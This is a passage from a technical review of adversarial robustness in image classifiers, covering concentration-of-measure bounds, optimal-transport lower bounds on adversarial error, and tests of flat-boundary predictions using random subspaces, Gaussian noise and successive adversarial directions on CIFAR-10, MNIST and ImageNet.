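The standard example is a normal distribution with independent coordinates of variance 1. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space (all points on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded, among regions of equal probability. Expanding any region of probability Φ(a) by a Euclidean distance ε therefore raises its probability to at least Φ(a + ε). For an error region of probability 1%, a is −2.33, so an expansion of 4.65 raises the probability to at least 99%. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical point has length 55, so a perturbation of about 8% of that length is enough to move 99% of points into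 the error region. The distance of 4.65 does not depend on the number of dimensions n, while the typical length grows like √n, so the relative distance shrinks like 1/√n, as in random networks.

Similar results hold for points spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube. Daniely summarises them as showing that, however such a space is divided into a few sizeable classes, most points lie close to another class. This version concerns the boundaries between classes, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors.

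All of this assumes that images fill the space in roughly this way. If every 3 were a copy of one image and every 7 a copy of another, a classifier could put its boundary halfway between them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss localised distributions, in which nearly all the probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. The theorems do not apply to these distributions, though a robust classifier may still not exist. Checking whether real images are localised is generally intractable.

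### Images from a generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, do not assume that the images themselves follow a normal distribution. They model each image as the output of a generator, a network that turns a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Each class corresponds to a region of latent vectors. Take everything outside one class and expand it. By the isoperimetric inequality, the expansion must cover a certain share of the class.
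2. Add up these shares over all classes. This gives the share of latent vectors that lie close to another class.
3. Use the generator's smoothness, which limits how far the image can move when the latent vector moves a given distance.

With ten equally common classes, the latent vectors outside any one class have total probability 0.9, which is Φ(1.28). Expanding that region by a distance of 0.158 raises its probability to at least Φ(1.44), or 0.925, so the expanded region covers at least a quarter of the class. A vector of 100 latent numbers typically has length 10, so for any classifier, at least 25% of latent vectors are within 1.6% of that length of another class.

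To turn this into a limit for images, Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early image generator, on CIFAR-10 and estimated the generator's smoothness numerically. For 25% of images, the limit was one tenth of the typical image norm.

They measured two distances from each generated image to the nearest image classified differently. For the in-distribution distance, that second image must also come from the generator. The unconstrained distance is the ordinary boundary distance and is never larger than the in-distribution distance, so the limit applies to both. The table gives the distance within which 25% of generated images have a class-changing perturbation, as a fraction of the typical norm. Both networks are Wide ResNets.

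| Distance | Limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vectors | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| Images, in-distribution | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Images, unconstrained | 0.10 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

After adversarial training, the in-distribution distance is still 12 times smaller than the limit, and the ordinary boundary distance is 50 times smaller. Without adversarial training, the ordinary boundary distance is 500 times smaller than the limit.

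The measured distances come from DeepFool, so the real gaps are probably larger. If DeepFool overestimated the distances by about 30%, as it did relative to FAB on other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the unconstrained distance would be about 0.0015 and the factor of 50 would become 65.

The factor of 50 is roughly the product of three smaller ones, which have different causes:

- **A factor of 4.4 between latent vectors.** With two classes, a flat boundary through the latent space attains the limit exactly. Irregular boundaries do much worse. If two classes alternate like a checkerboard of unit cubes in 100 dimensions, at least 63% of latent vectors are within 0.01 of the other class, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary through the centre. But ten classes cannot all be half-spaces, so no ten-class classifier attains the limit, and part of this factor comes from the limit itself.
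- **A further factor of 2.7 for in-distribution images.** The limit allows for the generator stretching distances by nearly its maximum amount everywhere. Fawzi and colleagues believe that this makes the limit too loose.
- **A further factor of 4.2 for unconstrained images.** This one comes from the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues prove that replacing each image with the nearest generated image before classifying it makes the unconstrained distance at least half the in-distribution distance.

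The limit of 0.10 is also only an estimate, because Fawzi and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the largest stretch around 100 latent vectors. If the search missed larger stretches, the true limit is higher. The theorem behind the table concerns generated images. For real images, they prove a limit on the mean distance, and this limit grows with the mismatch between the generator's distribution and the real one.

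### Pairs of images that are too close together

A limit can also come directly from a dataset. If a 3 and a 7 are at most 2β apart, an attacker with budget β can move both to their midpoint. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it can get at most one of the two images right under attack.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) computes the smallest possible adversarial error by solving an optimal transport problem, which matches one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching a 3 with a 7 is 0 if the two images conflict, meaning they are within 2β of each other, and 1 otherwise. With k images per class, the smallest possible adversarial error is M/(2k), where M is the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no image.

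In an example with β = 1, six images lie on a line, with 3s at −1.5, −1 and 1.5, and 7s at 0, 3 and 10. Four pairs of a 3 and a 7 are within distance 2, because the 7 at 0 conflicts with all three 3s and the 7 at 3 conflicts with the 3 at 1.5. At most two of these pairs can be chosen without using an image twice, for example −1 with 0 and 1.5 with 3, so every classifier gets at least two of the six images wrong under attack. A classifier that answers "3" below 1 and "7" above it achieves this minimum, with errors only on the images at 0 and 1.5.

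Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, using the ℓ2 norm. They used the digits 3 and 7 for MNIST, and classes 3 and 7 for CIFAR-10, which are cats and horses in the usual numbering. They then trained networks adversarially and attacked them with PGD on the same images. The networks' error exceeded the predicted minimum by an amount that grew with the perturbation budget. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

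The CIFAR-10 networks failed at a smaller budget than the MNIST networks, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart. Reducing every classifier to random guessing takes a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For ℓ∞, the minimum error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extended the calculation to cross-entropy loss and again found a gap at larger budgets. With more than two classes, the limit cannot be calculated from pairs of images alone. Suppose three equally likely images come from different classes and each pair has a point within reach of both. If no point is within reach of all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels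 is right half the time. If there is such a point, every classifier is wrong at least two thirds of the time.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) included conflicts among more than two images. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, they found about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but including these did not change the lower bound computed from pairs alone.

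The gap between trained networks and the minimum possible error was also wider with more classes. At a budget where the minimum for planes, birds and ships was close to zero, a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had an error of about 60% under APGD, compared with 67% for random guessing.

These minimum errors are for fitting a fixed set of images. If all images of different classes are more than 2β apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is robust at β on every training image, but it can still misclassify new images. A larger sample would also contain more close pairs, so the minimum error is likely higher for the full distribution than for the sample.

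### Estimating concentration from real images

Calculating h for real images would require knowing their distribution and searching every possible error region. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead use a sample of images and consider only simple regions. For ℓ∞, they group the images in the densest areas into clusters, cover each cluster with a box, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. For ℓ2, the error region is a union of balls. They choose the region using training images, then use test images to measure how much it expands.

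The table compares these regions with published results for robust networks. The two ℓ∞ networks were trained adversarially, and Schott and colleagues designed the ℓ2 network for MNIST.

| Dataset and budget | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack | Region's share | Share after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
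| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

Apart from sampling error, the last column gives the most adversarial error that concentration alone can force on a classifier with that ordinary error. It is not a proven minimum, because some other region might expand less. On CIFAR-10, at least 24 percentage points of the network's adversarial error must therefore have a cause other than concentration. For the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, the gap between its adversarial error and the last column was so small that Mahloujifar and colleagues judged the network to be close to the limit.

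Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) contradicted that judgement in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, where they searched for half-spaces instead. The distance from an image to a half-space has the same formula as for a linear classifier, so the expansion is easy to compute. They tried directions in which the images vary a lot and kept the half-space that grew least when expanded.

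They first tested both methods on normally distributed data with 784 coordinates, where the answer is known. A region of 5% should grow to 25.95% when the ℓ∞ budget is 1. The half-space method gave 26.37% and the earlier method 89.75%. On real images, the new estimates were also much lower:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Minimum size of region | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
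|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

A region can expand very little under perturbation. For example, a classifier might be wrong only on the brightest 5% of photographs. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can raise an image's average brightness by at most 0.031, so only images just below the cutoff become vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

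But no real network makes its mistakes this way. Networks tend to fail on images that are hard to label, and such images may be close to many others. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, therefore considered only error regions with ambiguous images. They used a dataset in which several people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's uncertainty score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If the official label is frog, and 80% of people chose frog and 15% chose bird, the score is 1 − 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.35.

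The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. Zhang and Evans then required the error region to have an average score of at least 0.17. For a classifier with an ordinary error of 8%, this requirement lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

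Ambiguous images thus explain part of the gap that concentration alone does not explain. However, the new limit applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on images this ambiguous, and a better search might raise it. Very ambiguous images are also rare. When Zhang and Evans let a robust network decline to classify the 2% of images with the highest ambiguity scores, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

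### Poor classifiers or loose limits

Attacks can only overestimate robustness, so all these gaps are at least as large as they look, and a better attack can only widen them. Even before Prescott and colleagues lowered the estimate for MNIST, Schott and colleagues' attacks had raised the ℓ∞-trained network's error to 12% at a perturbation size of 0.3, compared with the 10.70% in the table. A close match between an attack result and a limit therefore doesn't prove that a network is as robust as possible. Proving that would require a certified lower bound on the network's own minimal adversarial distances.

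Certified errors can instead make a gap look too large. Dai and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model with a certified error of 60% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, where their lower bound on any classifier's error is zero. The model's true error could be well below 60%, because a certificate can fail on an image even when the model's prediction is robust.

The measured distances are well within the limits, but this is weak evidence that concentration causes the vulnerability, because distances that are small for any other reason would also be within them. Refuting the limit that Fawzi and colleagues calculated would require certified distances above one tenth of the typical norm for more than 75% of the generated images.

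The limits are also a loose guide to what training can achieve, because they allow any function as a classifier, including one that memorises the training images or is wrong only on very bright photographs. Mahloujifar et al. and Prescott et al. construct their robust classifiers from the true labels and leave open whether a learning algorithm could find such classifiers.

Still, loose limits cannot explain why networks fail on their own training images. On those images, the calculation from close pairs and larger conflicts gives an error that some classifier can achieve, and the networks do not have to generalise to new images. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent such a classifier, or that training may fail to find it. Larger networks helped only slightly at small perturbation budgets and not at all at larger ones.

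## Testing predictions from random noise and boundary shape

Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a network's answer. If the decision boundary is nearly flat around an image, geometry determines how much larger. This leads to two predictions, one about attacks restricted to random directions and one about errors on noisy images. Both give a value for the distance, not just a limit on it, so an attack that overestimates the distance can hide a real mismatch with the prediction or create a false one.

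### Attacks within a random subspace

Suppose an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of the d dimensions of the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, predict that the smallest class-changing perturbation in this subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the boundary distance in ℓ2. For a flat boundary and no pixel limits, the derivation is short:

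1. With the score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.
2. A perturbation inside the subspace can use only w_S, the part of w that lies in the subspace. The distance becomes |f(x)|/‖w_S‖₂, which is longer by a factor of ‖w‖₂/‖w_S‖₂.
3. The subspace is random, so each of its m directions captures on average 1/d of the squared length of w. Hence ‖w_S‖₂² ≈ (m/d)‖w‖₂², and the factor is about √(d/m).

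An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times as long. With very few directions, the required length depends more on which directions are drawn. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the √d estimate is 55 times the boundary distance, but half of all directions need more than 82 times that distance.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this on small LeNet networks with 1,000 images each, drawing a new subspace for every image. They divided the subspace distance by the full-space distance and multiplied the ratio by √(m/d), so the result should be close to 1 if the prediction holds. The table gives means and standard deviations.

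| m/d | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |

Even a perfectly flat boundary would give an average ratio above 1, because unlucky subspaces raise the average. In the last row, where m is about 8 for MNIST and 31 for CIFAR-10, a flat boundary between two classes would give about 1.11 ± 0.33 and 1.02 ± 0.14, respectively. The MNIST network is therefore about as close to the prediction as a flat boundary would be, while the CIFAR-10 ratio is somewhat too high.

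Both distances came from a method similar to DeepFool, so both may be too long. The errors cancel in the ratio if both distances are too long by the same percentage, but if only the full-space distance is too long, the ratio comes out too small. If that distance is 30% too long, a true ratio of 1.3 would be measured as 1.0, which would hide a boundary that bends away from the image. A true ratio of 1.0 would be measured as 0.77, as if the boundary bent around the image.

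An overshoot of this size is possible, since Croce and Hein found DeepFool's mean ℓ2 distances to be 33% larger than FAB's on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 13% larger on MNIST networks. But if only the full-space search had overshot, the ratio would have dropped as soon as m fell below d. It was still 1.00 and 1.01 at a quarter of the dimensions, so the two searches probably had similar errors there. In smaller subspaces, the search may get easier and its error may shrink, which could still hide some curvature.

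### How flat the boundary has to be

The 2016 paper also covers curved boundaries. It measures curvature at each boundary point by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, using the side where this ball is smaller. R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between two classes. The √(d/m) prediction holds up to constant factors if the distance to the boundary is at most about 0.2·(m/d)·R, with a stricter limit when m is small.

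This condition is demanding. If the boundary distance is 0.2 and m/d is 1/100, R must be at least 100, while no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55 apart. R must be this large because a perturbation in the subspace has length 2 and runs almost parallel to the boundary. Over that length, a boundary of radius 100 bends by 2²/(2 × 100) = 0.02, already a tenth of the boundary distance.

Fawzi and colleagues did not measure R, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except at corners where the boundaries of two classes met. They also took the good match in their experiments as a sign of low curvature. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prediction could hold even on networks that violate it.

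A later study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), helps to explain the match. It measured curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in a few, many of which were shared between images. On LeNet, projecting an adversarial perturbation onto the subspace spanned by 200 of these shared directions kept 64% of its length, compared with 25% for random noise. The boundary therefore looks flat in a random subspace mostly because the subspace misses the directions that attacks use.

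Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong. They tested one closely related to the 2017 formula on spheres of radius 0.1, where every curvature should be 10. Its mean error was 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten. A single false zero among otherwise correct values would produce exactly these errors. If that is the cause, the error would hardly matter among 3,072 values. They also found that the boundaries of larger CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training tend to bow away from the image. That would push the ratio in the subspace test above 1, as the LeNet result suggests.

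### Tests in other norms

Franceschi and colleagues extended the flat-boundary prediction to noise drawn from ℓp balls. They first tested it on a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, for which the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. For each image, they found the radius at which 1.5% of random points changed the class. With one fitted constant (0.72), the predicted radii closely matched the measured ones for all the norms tested.

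The same constant worked for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, with distances from DeepFool. If DeepFool had overestimated these distances by a large factor, the predicted noise radii would have been too large by the same factor, unless curvature offset the error. The match is therefore some evidence that the overestimate was modest on that network.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often PGD succeeded in random subspaces at many budgets ε, rather than estimating minimal distances. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε·(m/d)^{1/q}, where ℓq is the dual of the attack's norm. With 1% of the dimensions (m/d = 0.01), the same success rate therefore requires a budget 10 times as large in ℓ2 but 100 times as large in ℓ∞. The rule partly failed for ℓ1, where the largest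 weight in the subspace matters more than the number of weights.

Attack error could distort this test too. With some standard step sizes, PGD only produced perturbations much smaller than its budget ε. Godfrey and colleagues corrected this with step sizes that depend on ε, the number of steps and, for ℓ∞, the dimension of the subspace. The curves would still align if PGD fell short equally in every subspace, so their match supports the scaling with m but doesn't show that PGD found the smallest perturbations.

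### Predicting the distance from noise errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a flat boundary to turn an error rate into a distance. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value. The noise moves the image toward the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the error region is a half-space at distance d*, the noise causes an error whenever that movement exceeds d*. The error rate μ is then Φ(−d*/σ), so

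$$d_2^*(x)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength typically has length 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, so a 1% error rate at that distance implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer.

To test this, Ford and colleagues found the σ that gave a 1% error rate on each test image and compared it with the length of the shortest perturbation PGD found. They used CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, on noisy images or adversarially, and ImageNet networks trained in the first two ways. Most results were close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with PGD distances longer than predicted.

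A weak attack would also push the results in that direction. PGD had a fixed budget of 1 and did not try to minimise the perturbation, so its distances may be too long, and none could exceed 1. A better attack might bring the adversarially trained network closer to the line, but might also move other networks below it. An attack distance well below the prediction is stronger evidence, because it shows that the error region is not a half-space at the predicted distance.

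Sampling error in the noise measurements is much smaller. For convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) reports that about 10,000 noisy samples are needed per image. With that many, a measured error rate of 1% is typically off by 0.1 percentage points, which changes the predicted distance by less than 2%.

Individual images can be far from the line. For one CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.04, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 and a PGD distance of 0.159. It lists the error rate as 0.21%, but the formula gives 0.115 for that rate and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1%. PGD's distance is 38% above 0.115 and 96% above 0.081, and the experiment doesn't show how much of either gap is attack error. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the class "miniature poodle" was 0.246, but PGD found an image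 classified as one at 0.189, so that boundary is definitely closer than predicted.

Ford and colleagues also measured distances from noisy copies of the images. For these copies, the inequality behind the concentration arguments proves that the median distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality only when the error region is a half-space. PGD gave medians close to this limit, which suggests that the networks were nearly as robust as their error rates in noise allow. This conclusion depends on PGD, since a stronger attack would find shorter distances and put the medians further below the limit.

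They did not compare distances this way on MNIST. They found that the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network was less accurate than an ordinary one in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 (78.2% compared with 96.9%). They attribute this to the network thresholding pixels, which makes the flat-boundary model a poor fit. ℓ2 attacks also disagreed most on this network, so PGD distances would have been a poor test there.

### Successive adversarial directions

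Random subspaces reveal little about the directions in which the boundary is closest. Paiton and colleagues therefore searched for those directions one after another:

1. Find a short perturbation that changes the class and keeps the pixels in range.
2. Find another, with the added requirement that it is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.
3. Repeat until there are 50 directions.
4. Choose 100 random directions within the subspace they span, and use binary search to find the boundary along each.

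They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two large architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The next table, calculated from their accuracy figures for ResNet-50, shows the share of images whose predicted class could be changed by moving no farther than the stated length in a given direction.

| Training | ℓ2 length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
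| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 81% |

Distances to the boundary grew slowly with the number of dimensions, and fastest over the first few. Adversarial training made them several times longer without changing this pattern. It also made the distances within a subspace vary less relative to the subspace's longest axis. The results for random directions make the boundary look slightly closer than it is, because the study left out boundary points beyond the pixel range. This excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

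If the boundary were a single flat surface, the first direction would point straight at it, and every direction orthogonal to the first would run parallel to it and never reach it. With ten classes there could be up to nine flat boundaries, which is still too few to explain 50 directions. Either the boundaries curve, or the search did not find the shortest perturbations.

The second possibility matters because a first direction that is slightly wrong leaves part of the shortest route for later directions to use. For a flat boundary at distance d*, orthogonal perturbations of lengths r₁, r₂ and so on must satisfy

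$$\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i^2}\le\frac{1}{(d^*)^2}.$$

Suppose the first perturbation has length 0.11 and the next nine have length 0.25, roughly as in the ordinary network, and all ten lead to the same class. If the boundary were flat, it would have to be at a distance of 0.066 or less to produce these lengths, so the first attack distance would be at least 66% too long. A smaller attack error could still make a curved boundary look more curved than it is. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are upper bounds and expect better searches to leave the conclusions unchanged. They did not check the distances against exact or certified ones.

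*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) relied on the same flat approximation to count adversarial directions. If every perturbation has length r, the inequality allows at most (r/d*)² orthogonal ones, or four if r is twice the boundary distance. But the paper's method clipped the perturbed images to the pixel range, which changes the angles between perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the method on 100 MNIST images, no two perturbations were exactly orthogonal after clipping.

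Their own method keeps the perturbations orthogonal and within the pixel range, but it performed poorly on MNIST. It found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, and distances grew much faster than on CIFAR-10. For the ordinary network, perturbations of length up to 2 lowered accuracy to 2% along the first direction, but only to 72% along the fourth. A flatter boundary could explain this difference, but so could the pixel range, since most MNIST pixels are already at a limit, or a search that failed more often in the later directions.
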